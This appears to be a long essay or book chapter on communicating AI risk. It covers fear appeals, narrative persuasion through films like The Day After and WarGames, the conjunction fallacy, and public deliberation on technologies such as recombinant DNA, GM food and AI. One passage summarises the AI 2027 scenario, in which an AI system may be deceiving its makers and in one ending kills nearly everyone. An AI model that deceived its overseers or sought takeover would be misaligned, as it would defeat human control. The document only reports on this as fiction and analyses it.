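Coxon's post was about as high on threat as a message can be, but close to zero on efficacy. Witte's model predicts that many readers would stop thinking about it or look for reasons to dismiss it, and Trump soon gave them one with the word "hoax". Tannenbaum's averages suggest that the post would still have a small positive effect. Nobody randomly assigned people to read it, so we can't say which prediction was right. Its enormous audience doesn't help us decide, because gloomy messages in the climate experiment spread well even when they didn't make people work.

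Coxon's failure to tell readers what to do is partly defensible. He had no special knowledge of legislation, and if he had demanded strict regulation, readers who dislike it might have doubted the danger more, as in the experiments on solution aversion and geoengineering. Some of his readers also didn't need instructions, since a senator can draft a bill and a chief executive can delay a model. A warning that leaves most of the public helpless may still influence the few people with power.

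Here is a short warning, written for illustration, that gives people nothing to do:

> AI companies are racing to build systems that can improve themselves. Many of the people building them think these systems could kill us all within ten years, and nobody knows how to control them.

Here it is with a response:

> AI companies are racing to build systems that can improve themselves. Many of the people building them think these systems could kill us all within ten years, and nobody knows how to control them. Congress could let the government test the most powerful models and block the dangerous ones. You can call your representative this week and ask whether they would vote for that. The call takes five minutes, and legislators do change their votes when voters call.

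A field experiment in Michigan gives the last sentence some support. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which state legislators would get calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. They reported in 2015 that the calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. A member of Congress facing the AI industry's lobbyists may be harder to persuade.

On this evidence, the longer version should produce more calls. Suppose 5% of people would call after reading the short one. Tannenbaum's averages with and without efficacy differ by 0.22 standard deviations. If willingness to call follows a bell curve, a shift of that size would raise the share to almost 8%, or about 270 extra calls for every 10,000 readers. The true gain could easily be smaller, because Tannenbaum was comparing different studies, mostly about health, and many measured intentions rather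 than actions. It could also be larger if readers of the short version don't know there is anyone to call.

I expect the two versions to raise concern by similar amounts, except among people who dislike regulation, who might find the longer one less believable. People might share the shorter one more. Most of either version's effect would probably fade within weeks, so a campaign should send the longer version shortly before a vote.

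Neither version would do much to help readers understand why a machine might resist control, how much experts disagree about the danger, or whether government testing would catch it. The longer version also presents one remedy as the obvious one. To deliberate, readers would need to hear about others, including a halt, an international agreement and leaving the companies alone, and what might go wrong with each. Covering all that takes more than five minutes and, judging by the evidence about messages, would probably produce fewer calls.

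## What films, novels and scenarios do

Comparing ways of controlling AI takes more than five minutes, and a film or a novel can hold people's attention for hours. Storytellers can use that time to show how one decision leads to the next. They can also get people to accept claims that those people would dispute in an essay.

### Narrative transportation

Psychologists call absorption in a story narrative transportation. In 2000 Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed that it changes beliefs roughly as follows:

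1. The story takes up a reader's attention. She pictures the scenes, feels for the characters and stops noticing the room.
2. She has little attention left for checking claims, and little wish to check them, because arguing with a story spoils it.
3. Afterwards she remembers the events a little as if she had lived through them, and her feelings about the characters affect how she judges similar people.
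4. Her beliefs move toward what the story implies, even if nobody in it states a moral.

Green and Brock gave students a story in which a psychiatric patient on day release stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Students who felt more absorbed agreed more with what the story implied, for instance that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. They also circled fewer passages when asked to mark anything that seemed false. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made no difference. One murder is very poor evidence about psychiatric patients in general, so an absorbing story can push people toward a bad policy.

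In 2016 Kurt Braddock and James Dillard combined the results of dozens of experiments. The correlation between encountering a story and agreeing with it was 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes and 0.17 for intentions. It was 0.23 for behaviour, but only five studies measured behaviour. A correlation of 0.19 means that someone who encountered the story would agree with it more than someone who didn't about 61% of the time, close to the 58% for fear appeals. Fiction persuaded people about as well as nonfiction. As in a typical framing experiment, most participants encountered one story and no opposing argument.

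### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear missiles hit Kansas City and the people of nearby Lawrence, Kansas, try to survive the aftermath. *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, and *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts it at more than 80 million. Either figure makes it one of the most watched programmes in American history up to then.

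Both sides of the nuclear debate expected the 1983 television film *The Day After* to change minds. Activists who wanted the superpowers to freeze their arsenals organised viewing parties, while the publisher of the conservative *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria". Doctors cleared their schedules for the distraught patients they expected the next day.

Social scientists were ready as well. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed the many studies of the film, and they mostly agree:

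| What researchers measured | What happened after the broadcast |
|---|---|
| How much people thought about nuclear war | Rose, then faded within several weeks |
| Expectations of the aftermath (food, medical care, survivors) | Became considerably bleaker |
| Worry and hopelessness | Rose in several studies, for at least a couple of weeks |
| Requests for information from antinuclear groups | Rose |
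| Views on arms control and defence spending | No measurable change |

Many of these changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched *The Day After*. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed the same households two weeks before the broadcast and again after it, and concluded that the publicity had contributed to the effect. Comparing viewers with non-viewers can therefore miss a famous film's effect, because if both groups become equally worried, the comparison shows no difference.

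The studies differ on whether the film made people feel helpless. Fiske found essentially no change in people's sense that they could influence war and peace, but Schofield and Pavelchak found that this sense weakened. Even so, Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents became more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

Policy views stayed where they were for several reasons. About 77% of Americans already supported a freeze by both sides, so support had limited room to grow. The film also recommended nothing. Its makers turned down the Pentagon's help because the Pentagon wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union, and a reference to American missiles in Europe was cut from the script. Viewers could therefore draw their own moral. Overpeck describes two politically active families whom a news programme interviewed afterwards.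 Both thought the film opposed nuclear deterrence, but one called it a slap in the face for complacent people and the other called it propaganda.

Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC straight after the film and said it showed that nuclear war was unacceptable, which had been the basis of American policy for decades. Crossen and colleagues ran telephone surveys that evening, before and after the broadcast, and found that views on weapons had not changed but support for President Reagan had risen.

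*Amerika*, a 1987 ABC series about life under Soviet occupation, had the opposite politics but also did little to change opinions on military spending. The American think tank EPPC (1987) reported polls from before and after the series. Beforehand, 45% of respondents thought the country spent too much on its military, and afterwards 42% of viewers did. The share who thought it spent too little stayed at 15%.

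### Later films and public opinion

*The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film in which climate change brings on a new ice age within days, seems to have made its viewers more concerned about global warming. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed 529 American adults, including 139 who had seen the film. About 83% of those viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of the others. People who already worried about the climate may have been more likely to see it, though Leiserowitz allowed for differences in politics and background.

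Only about a tenth of American adults saw the film in cinemas. Even if it caused the whole 11-point gap, it would have raised national concern by about one point, unless the publicity also affected people who didn't see it.

For a British study of the same film, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned cinema-goers before and after they watched it. Viewers came out more concerned about climate change but less convinced that it would cause extreme events. Perhaps the film's instant ice age made milder forecasts seem exaggerated too.

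In 2018 Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published a survey experiment on fully autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". Americans who had seen more films about armed, intelligent machines were more opposed to the weapons. To test whether the films were influencing their answers, Young and Carpenter asked some people about science fiction before asking about weapons. Asking about science fiction first made little difference to most people, but it strengthened opposition among those who had watched the most of these films.

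The experiment varied only the reminder, not how many films people had seen. People who already dislike war machines may enjoy films in which the machines go wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that *The Terminator* turned the public against military robots. The safest conclusion is that science fiction fans use the genre in their reasoning when a question reminds them of it.

### Stories that reach decision-makers

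A film could matter without changing the polls if it changed the mind of one powerful viewer. Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before the public did. He wrote in his diary that day that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed" (*Diary Entry*, 1983).

Writers disagree about what followed this entry. Craig (2023), in *‘The Day After’*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. According to a Gizmodo article, however, Reagan thought the film vindicated his tough policy. The diary supports the second reading of his first reaction, because he went on to write that America had to do all it could to have a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war. According to Overpeck, Reagan kept insisting on new missiles in Europe and wanted faster research on missile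 defence.

Reagan's tone did soften soon afterwards. In a televised speech on 16 January 1984, he said that if the Soviet government wanted peace, there would be peace. But he had other reasons to soften it. In early November, NATO had rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and Soviet forces had responded with unusual preparations. In his diary for 18 November, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that America should reassure them (National Security Archive, 2013). He also had a briefing that autumn on the plans for fighting a nuclear war, which he found sobering. A press article posted by the National Security Archive attributes the speech to Able Archer.

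The exercise fits the timing better than the film does, since Reagan wrote about reassuring the Soviets a week after the exercise ended and more than five weeks after he saw the film. The film may still have helped him picture what the briefing described. It didn't dominate his thoughts on the night it was broadcast, when he wrote in his diary about missing his wife and watching an Errol Flynn film.

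The case of *WarGames* is clearer. In this 1983 film, a teenager looking for new computer games breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. Reagan saw it in June. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), he described the plot at a meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive that set a national policy for protecting government computers.

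The film seems to have put an existing warning on the president's agenda. Experts had been saying for years that networked computers were vulnerable, and the screenwriters had consulted one of them, Willis Ware, who had described the problem in 1967. It also helped that a group of young people from Milwaukee broke into a computer at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory that same summer.

Novels have occasionally prompted governments to act. After Upton Sinclair described Chicago's meatpacking plants in *The Jungle* (1906), President Theodore Roosevelt sent two investigators, and Congress passed a meat inspection law within months. Sinclair had wanted readers to sympathise with the workers and turn to socialism, but they were more upset about what was in the meat. In 1998 Bill Clinton read Richard Preston's *The Cobra Event*, about an engineered virus, asked officials whether such an attack was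 possible, and met outside experts. His government then sought more money for defences against biological weapons.

These presidents asked someone to check whether the danger was real, and the answer could have been no. They did not have to treat fiction as evidence, which would have been a mistake. A story that reaches a leader is therefore most useful when experts can answer the question it raises and have already worked out a remedy.

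These examples may not be typical, because people retell the cases in which a policy followed. Reagan watched more than 300 films as president, and hardly anyone discusses the ones that changed nothing. Researchers also cannot randomly assign films to presidents, so evidence about leaders will probably always be weaker than evidence about the public.

### Stories about one's own life

Films show what might happen to other people. For *The As-If Machine*, Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues at the University of Michigan built an AI system that instead helps people write about how a future event would affect their own lives. A participant answers questions about their circumstances, and the system writes an opening for them to continue. When they pause, it suggests a few more words, which they can accept or ignore.

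The researchers ran two experiments. In the personal story used in the first, with 1,007 Americans, the participant had to wait 14 months for an appointment because of cuts to the training of medical specialists. In the one used in the second, with 894, an attack on satellites disrupted everyday life. Some participants instead read an expert's story on the same topic, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows the personal story's effect in standard deviations.

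| Effect of the personal story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Both risks came to feel closer by about the same amount, but support for action rose much more for satellites than for science funding. The researchers' main explanation is that people already had settled opinions about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites in the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of the differences in people's views on it. The personal story raised support among participants who knew little about science funding but had almost no effect on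 support among those who knew more.

Some people also became so interested in their own problem that they forgot the policy. One participant wrote that they had focused more on science funding in their own life than on science funding overall. Someone who imagines waiting 14 months for a doctor may conclude that they need better insurance, unless the story makes clear why the wait is so long.

Some participants didn't believe the details. The 14-month wait helped some of them imagine the consequences but gave others a specific claim to reject. Disbelief can't explain why the satellite experiment produced the larger change, though, because complaints about plausibility were more common in that experiment.

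The two topics are also hard to compare because the experiments measured policy views differently. The first used only two questions, one of them about how much American science had benefited the participant. The second used seven, all about satellite security. Both measured opinions immediately after the writing, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted.

If settled opinions keep stories from changing minds, stories about AI may become less effective as the subject becomes more familiar and partisan. A person who writes about losing their job to AI might feel the threat keenly and still support whatever their party supports. A campaigner could also use the method to make an invented risk feel as close as a real one.

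### Current stories about AI

The best-known recent scenario is *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-writers published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, and China steals one of its models. Then a newspaper learns that OpenBrain's latest system may be deceiving its makers, and a small committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the race with China continues and AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and regains control, but a handful of people end up with enormous power.

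By Kahn's standard, this is a good use of a scenario because it identifies a decision on which the outcome depends. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. But when Douthat asked whether the United States might pause, Vance worried that China would not. A reader who already believes there is a race can find support for racing in a story about where the race leads, much as Reagan found support for deterrence in *The Day After*.

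Nobody seems to have published a study of how *AI 2027* affected its readers' beliefs, so claims about its influence rest on its fame and on anecdotes like this one.

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell that premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026. Roher is expecting his first child and worries about the world it will grow up in. He talks first to people who expect catastrophe, then to optimists, and eventually to the heads of the AI companies.

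The film's supporters think it can help people act together. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), Tristan Harris, a campaigner who appears in it, compares AI development to an arms race. He argues that the race will change once people fear everyone losing more than they fear losing to a rival. This may be right, but each rival would also have to know that the others were afraid and have some way to check that they had slowed down.

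The linguist Emily Bender, who is also in the film, strongly dislikes it. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) complain that Roher repeats the claims of alarmists and enthusiasts without checking them. For example, nobody challenges a speaker who suggests that AI can uncover the patterns of the entire universe. They prefer Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, which links AI to the history of statistics and eugenics and covers the industry's workers and its effects on the environment.

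The complaint about fact-checking is serious, because viewers can't weigh two forecasts if the film gives them no reason to trust either. But Bender rejects the idea that extreme risk from AI deserves a hearing, so she is partly objecting to the subject. Veatch's film is selective too, since it favours the narrative of present-day harm. Researchers could test whether either film leaves viewers better informed by giving them the same factual quiz before and after, but no such study exists.

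Hollywood has mostly looked for villains in the technology industry. *Tech CEOs* (Siegler, 2026) lists four films from the autumn and winter of 2026 about technology leaders: *The Social Reckoning*, about Mark Zuckerberg; *Musk*, a documentary; *You Can See Everything*, about Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos; and *Artificial*, about the turmoil at OpenAI. *How ‘You Can See Everything’ Exacts Hollywood’s Revenge on Big Tech* (Zeitchik, 2026) describes them as storytellers' revenge on engineers. *Hollywood turns on big tech* (Sottile, 2026) reports that Sam Altman thinks *Artificial* looks terrible.

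Chow (2026), in *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian*, suggests that dystopian films about tech could harm the industry's AI ambitions or backfire on Hollywood. No one has studied their effects yet, so both outcomes are guesses. *Artificial* is due at Christmas, which leaves researchers a few weeks to survey people beforehand. After the release, they should survey the same people again, whether or not they saw the film, and ask about particular policies as well as about Altman.

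### What stories cost

The details that help people imagine a scenario also make it less likely, because two things can't both happen more often than either one does. This is the conjunction rule. For a chain of three events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance that a company automates most of its AI research by a certain date. If it does, there is a 30% chance that a foreign government steals the system. If both happen, there is a 25% chance that the company's own government takes over the laboratory. The chance of the first two events together is then 12%, and of all three 3%. A novelist needs all three for a good plot, but a forecast that includes them all is much less likely to come true than one that includes only the first.

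People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader event that includes it. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended, and their average was 0.47%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. But the invasion gave a cause for the suspension, which made it easier for the forecasters to believe.

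Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. Some, including Gerd Gigerenzer, have objected that people may understand "probable" to mean something like "plausible". Far fewer people make the mistake when they are asked for a number of cases out of 100, so writers of scenarios might help readers avoid it by saying in how many of 100 possible futures each step happens.

The opposite mistake, underestimating the total risk, matters as much for AI. Suppose there are 30 ways people could lose control of AI, each with a 1% chance, and no two can happen together. The total chance is 30%. A reader gripped by one of these stories might put the danger at 10%, which is ten times too high for that story but only a third of the total. A critic who shows that the story is impossible lowers the total only to 29%. Critics such as Andrew Ng reasonably ask for a specific route to extinction, but any specific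 route will be unlikely, and that is little evidence about the total.

Vivid stories don't always make an event seem more likely. Fiske reports that the film *The Day After* had essentially no effect on how likely people thought nuclear war was, although it changed what they expected the war to be like. So a gripping scenario may distort people's picture of a danger more than their estimate of how likely it is.

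Plots also tend to focus on individuals rather than institutions. In *Aaron Sorkin’s ‘The Social Reckoning’ Is Obsessed With Mark Zuckerberg*, the digital media scholar Sampson (2026) objects that the film's portrayal of Zuckerberg as a monster sometimes hides what is wrong with social media's business model. A viewer who blames Zuckerberg might want to replace him, but the company would still make money the same way.

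Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In the 1980s Shanto Iyengar showed people television reports on poverty. Those who saw reports about a particular poor person tended to hold the poor responsible for poverty, while those who saw reports about national trends tended to hold society or the government responsible. A film about AI that concentrates on one chief executive might have a similar effect. If the problem is that no company dares to slow down while its rivals continue, replacing one chief executive with a better person would solve very little.

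*WarGames* partly avoids this problem. It has no human villain, and the danger comes from officials who have handed decisions about nuclear war to a computer. But a clever teenager still saves the world, whereas Reagan's directive mostly decided which agencies were responsible for which computers. It gave the National Security Agency a large role in protecting civilian systems. This worried members of Congress, and in 1987 Congress moved much of that role to a civilian agency. A film about that dispute would attract few viewers, though it was the part of the decision that most needed public debate.

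After showing *The Day After*, ABC tried to supply some of what the film left out by broadcasting a live discussion. Carl Sagan, Henry Kissinger, Robert McNamara and others argued about nuclear weapons, then took questions from the studio audience. Kissinger complained that the film was simple-minded and would encourage the country to make policy by scaring itself. According to Overpeck, the audience was calm and well informed. Several people had taken notes during the film, and one introduced her question with a scholarly argument against a unilateral freeze.

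## Public engagement and deliberation on dangerous technologies

ABC's studio audience could question Henry Kissinger and Carl Sagan but had no decision to make. Governments, research funders and companies sometimes ask ordinary people what to do about a risky technology, and occasionally follow their advice. How they consult people depends partly on why they think people object to technologies.

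### The deficit model

Sociologists use the term "deficit model" for the assumption that people oppose a technology because they don't understand it, and that informing them will end their opposition. An official who assumes this will respond to a protest by issuing a leaflet that explains the technology.

The best-known case against it comes from the sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In May 1986 rain brought radioactive caesium from Chernobyl down on their hills. Ministers first said there was nothing to worry about, then in June stopped farmers in parts of Cumbria from moving or slaughtering their sheep. Officials expected the ban to last three weeks, but some farms remained under restrictions until 2012. Government scientists had relied on research into clay soils, which bind caesium, but the hills have acid, peaty soils, where the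 grass kept absorbing it.

The scientists also tested whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would help, and fenced sheep in on the treated plots. Farmers told them that hill sheep lose condition when they can't roam, which would spoil the results. The scientists went ahead, and later abandoned the experiment for that reason. Although the farmers knew less physics than the scientists, they knew more about hill sheep, and by then they had good reason to doubt further reassurances.

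Alan Irwin describes a similar dispute in *Citizen Science* (1995). The British government's advisers judged the weedkiller 2,4,5-T safe as long as workers used it as directed. Farmworkers replied that they often couldn't follow the directions, because they lacked the right equipment or their employers wanted the job finished. The weedkiller's safety depended on both its toxicity and how workers used it on farms, and the advisers were experts only on its toxicity.

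Surveys suggest that people's knowledge of science has little to do with their support for it. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found a correlation of about 0.08 between how much people knew about science and how favourably they viewed it, so knowledge accounted for less than 1% of the variation in attitudes. Information can also divide people. In a 2009 experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, Americans who read a balanced account of nanotechnology were more divided along the lines of their values than those who read nothing, which fits identity-protective cognition.

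But ignorance sometimes matters. Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2019 that the most extreme opponents of genetically modified food scored lowest on a test of scientific knowledge but rated their own understanding highest. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, asked people about using AI to help decide where refugees should live, which welfare recipients should get help finding work, and which prisoners should get parole. In this study, which included a control group, people who learned about these uses became more supportive overall. They had also talked with other participants, so the information may not explain all of the change.

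The deficit model is therefore a poor general explanation of opposition, though it may be right about a particular person or mistake. It also wrongly treats every objection as a factual one. Someone who knows exactly how a parole algorithm works may still think a judge should decide.

### Upstream engagement

In *See-through Science* (2004), James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis of the British think tank Demos argued that officials usually consult the public too late. By the time people hear about a technology, companies have invested in it and regulators have decided which questions count, so people can only accept or reject it. "Upstream" engagement means consulting people earlier, while researchers and funders can still change direction. It asks them about the technology's risks, but also what it is for, who will own it, and who will pay if it goes wrong.

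Consulting the public early has a drawback, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but its effects are hard to foresee. By the time they are obvious, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive. People consulted early may therefore have nothing definite to discuss, but waiting until the effects are clear may leave them no real choice.

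Public consultation about chatbots and hiring software comes late, because they are already in use. The public could still consider superintelligence early, since nobody has built it, but the companies trying to build it would have to be willing to wait for an answer.

### Three earlier technologies

| Case | Who took part | Timing | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1975 | About 140 people, mostly biologists | Before any products existed | How can laboratories do this research safely? | Research resumed under graded safety rules |
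| Cambridge, 1976–77 | Eight residents, none of whom did this research | Before Harvard had its new laboratory | Should the city allow the riskier experiments? | Yes, with extra safeguards |
| *GM Nation?*, 2003 | Anyone who wished, plus 77 recruits | After the food had reached the shops | What do you think of GM crops and food? | Mostly hostile answers; decisions crop by crop |
| Nanotechnology, 2004–08 | Several small groups of recruits | Before most people had heard of it | What do you hope for and fear, and what should we fund? | Some influence on research funding |

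#### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium related to ones that live in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to hold off on the most worrying experiments until they could meet.

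Scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They matched precautions to danger, so a risky experiment would need a sealed laboratory, bacteria too weak to survive outside it, or both. They ruled out a few experiments altogether. The US government turned this scheme into guidelines in 1976.

The biologists had taken a speculative danger seriously before it hurt anyone, even though this set their own work back somewhat. But they also chose what to discuss, and the organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Almost everyone in the room had an interest in resuming the research. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

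In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave residents a say after Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments and some of its own biologists objected. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a televised hearing and wondered aloud whether the researchers might produce an incurable disease or a monster, fulfilling "Dr. Frankenstein's dream". The city council asked for a pause in the riskier work, and the city manager appointed a review board that included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a businessman.

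Over months of meetings, the board's members visited laboratories, questioned scientists on both sides and staged a mock trial in which the two sides cross-examined each other. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing the research with more safeguards than the federal guidelines required, including checks on whether the bacteria were escaping and a city committee to supervise the work. The council made the recommendations law in February.

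Vellucci's question about escaped bacteria deserved an answer, even though a few months after the vote he asked the president of the National Academy of Sciences to investigate whether recombinant DNA was responsible for sightings of an orange-eyed creature and a hairy nine-foot one. The board found an answer by asking people who could check. Its members didn't need to trust Harvard, because they could impose conditions on it. Many biotechnology companies later set up in Cambridge. Some people credit the city's clear rules, but the presence of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is probably a better explanation.

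The board is only modest evidence that lay people generally judge such questions well. An official picked its members, and it faced one local question with an obvious compromise. No serious accident with recombinant DNA followed, but that doesn't show whether the extra safeguards were necessary.

#### Genetically modified food in Britain

British shoppers were at first willing to buy genetically modified (GM) food. From 1996 two supermarket chains sold a purée made from GM tomatoes, with a clear label and a lower price, and it sold well. That same year, after years of insisting that British beef was safe, ministers admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease". American GM soya then began to arrive mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers couldn't tell which foods contained it. By early 1999 newspapers were attacking "Frankenstein food", and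 the supermarkets soon removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

The government held its public debate, *GM Nation?*, in June and July 2003. Anyone could attend one of more than 600 meetings or fill in a questionnaire. About 37,000 people filled in the questionnaire, and more than half of them said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain.

People who attend public meetings about GM crops tend to have strong views already. The debate's organisers had expected this, so they also recruited 77 people who were not active on the issue, divided them into ten groups and had each group meet twice, two weeks apart. These people were less hostile to GM crops at the start than those at the public meetings. As they learned more, they became more willing to accept that GM crops might help medicine or poor countries, but also more worried about the risks and more doubtful of the companies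 and the government. Academics who evaluated the debate also surveyed a representative sample of the public and found that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and about four in ten did neither.

The questionnaires exaggerated public hostility to GM food, so officials had some reason not to treat them as a vote. The recruits' distrust is harder to dismiss. Under the deficit model, which attributes public opposition to a lack of knowledge, two weeks of learning should have reassured them. They also had reason to doubt the government's assurances about GM food, because it had recently been wrong about the safety of beef.

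Many participants suspected that ministers had already decided. In March 2004 the government rejected both a general ban and a general approval. It accepted one type of maize with conditions. It opposed the beet and oilseed rape, mainly because its field trials had found that the way farmers managed those crops harmed wildlife. The trial results came out after the debate ended, so participants argued without the most relevant evidence. The maize's developer, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks and blamed the conditions. British farmers have not grown GM crops commercially since.

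The debate did not restore trust, and may have come too late to do so. An earlier one might have gone better, but the beef scandal would still have damaged trust in food regulators.

#### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre, became associated with a science fiction scenario called "grey goo". In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny machines able to build copies of themselves might multiply out of control and consume all life on Earth. In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), a swarm of such machines hunts the main characters. In 2003 newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, and the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology.

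The July 2004 report by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering discussed grey goo, the fear that self-copying machines would multiply out of control, only briefly. An annex explained why experts saw no prospect of such machines in the foreseeable future. Most of the report concerned the risk that materials safe at ordinary sizes might be toxic as particles small enough to enter cells. It recommended that regulators treat these particles as new chemicals and that factories avoid releasing them until researchers knew more. Eric Drexler, who coined the term "grey goo", published a paper that year agreeing that useful nanotechnology would not need self-copying machines.

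The report also called for early public dialogue. In a survey for the study, only 29% of British adults had heard of nanotechnology. In 2005 a "NanoJury" of about 20 people in West Yorkshire spent several evenings questioning scientists. Its requests included plain English labels on products containing manufactured nanoparticles. In 2008 a national research funder had 44 people discuss six possible medical uses of nanotechnology. They liked technologies that would help prevent illness or deliver drugs to the right part of the body, and were less keen on devices that would diagnose and treat patients automatically. The funder took their preferences into account in its next call for proposals.

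Nanotechnology never faced the hostility that GM food did. Dialogues with a few dozen people can't have calmed a country that mostly hadn't heard of them, though Wilsdon and other supporters of upstream engagement would like to take some credit. Nanotechnology also did not come just after a beef scandal, and it reached shops in sunscreen and tennis rackets, which people could choose not to buy.

The way experts handled grey goo is a better model. They responded briefly to the frightening scenario, gave their reasons, and used the attention to raise a more likely danger. The same approach would not dispel fears about superintelligence, because many AI experts share them.

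### How citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls work

Participants in *GM Nation?* selected themselves, while an official selected those in Cambridge. Organisers now usually prefer a lottery. A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly selected people, often between 30 and 150, who study an issue and write recommendations. A deliberative poll involves more people, often several hundred, and measures how their opinions change. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains, the political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in the late 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly.

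Both follow roughly the same steps:

1. Organisers invite thousands of people at random. From those who accept, they draw a group that resembles the population in age, sex, education and sometimes politics.
2. Participants in a deliberative poll answer a questionnaire before they learn anything. Some assemblies do this too.
3. Everyone receives a briefing that people on different sides of the issue have checked for balance.
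4. Participants discuss it in small groups. A moderator stops anyone from dominating, and each group agrees on questions for the experts.
5. Experts who disagree with each other answer those questions in front of everyone.
6. An assembly drafts proposals and votes on them. In a poll, participants privately answer the original questionnaire again.

The better polls also include a control group of people who answer both questionnaires but don't deliberate. Suppose support for an AI law rises from 40% to 55% among participants, and from 41% to 46% in the control group because of something in the news that week. Deliberation then accounts for only 10 of the participants' 15 points.

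Random selection also matters. Kestin and Soares found that 93% of the people who answered both surveys at the Harvard talk agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll.

Deliberation can change opinions a great deal. In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters to Dallas for a long weekend. Among the Republicans there, the share who wanted to make illegal immigrants go home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. According to *DeliberationBench*, deliberative polls like this one narrow political divisions on complex policy questions, rather than on symbolic ones that people treat as part of their identity. Deliberation may therefore do less to reduce disagreement about AI risk if views on it become a sign of party loyalty.

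### Deliberation about AI

#### French-speaking Switzerland

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 people spent two weekends in November 2025 discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. On the first weekend, participants heard from researchers and two members of parliament, then grouped their concerns into eight issues. On the second weekend, they narrowed these to five and wrote 20 proposals, editing the final wording together.

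They wanted a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI users and providers, a label for human-made work, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. The introduction they helped write describes AI as a "good servant, bad master" and calls for limits on the decisions it can make alone.

At the end, 39 of the 40 participants filled in a questionnaire. On average, they reported a more favourable view of AI than they had held at the beginning. The change was statistically significant, but there was no control group, so some of it might have happened anyway. Liking AI more evidently didn't make them less keen on regulating it, which is unwelcome to companies that hope public education will weaken demands for rules.

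The sponsor had an interest in the outcome. An EPFL professor gave the introductory talk, and one of the participants' proposals was for lasting public funding for AI research at EPFL and other universities. Participants rated EPFL's team 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, though people can't easily notice what a briefing leaves out. They may also have favored university research before they arrived. In a survey beforehand, 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, while 10% trusted technology companies.

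The EPFL AI Center promised to circulate the proposals as a "working basis" for academic and political debate. The center cannot create a federal office, and no politician had committed to responding to the proposals.

#### The companies' forum on AI agents

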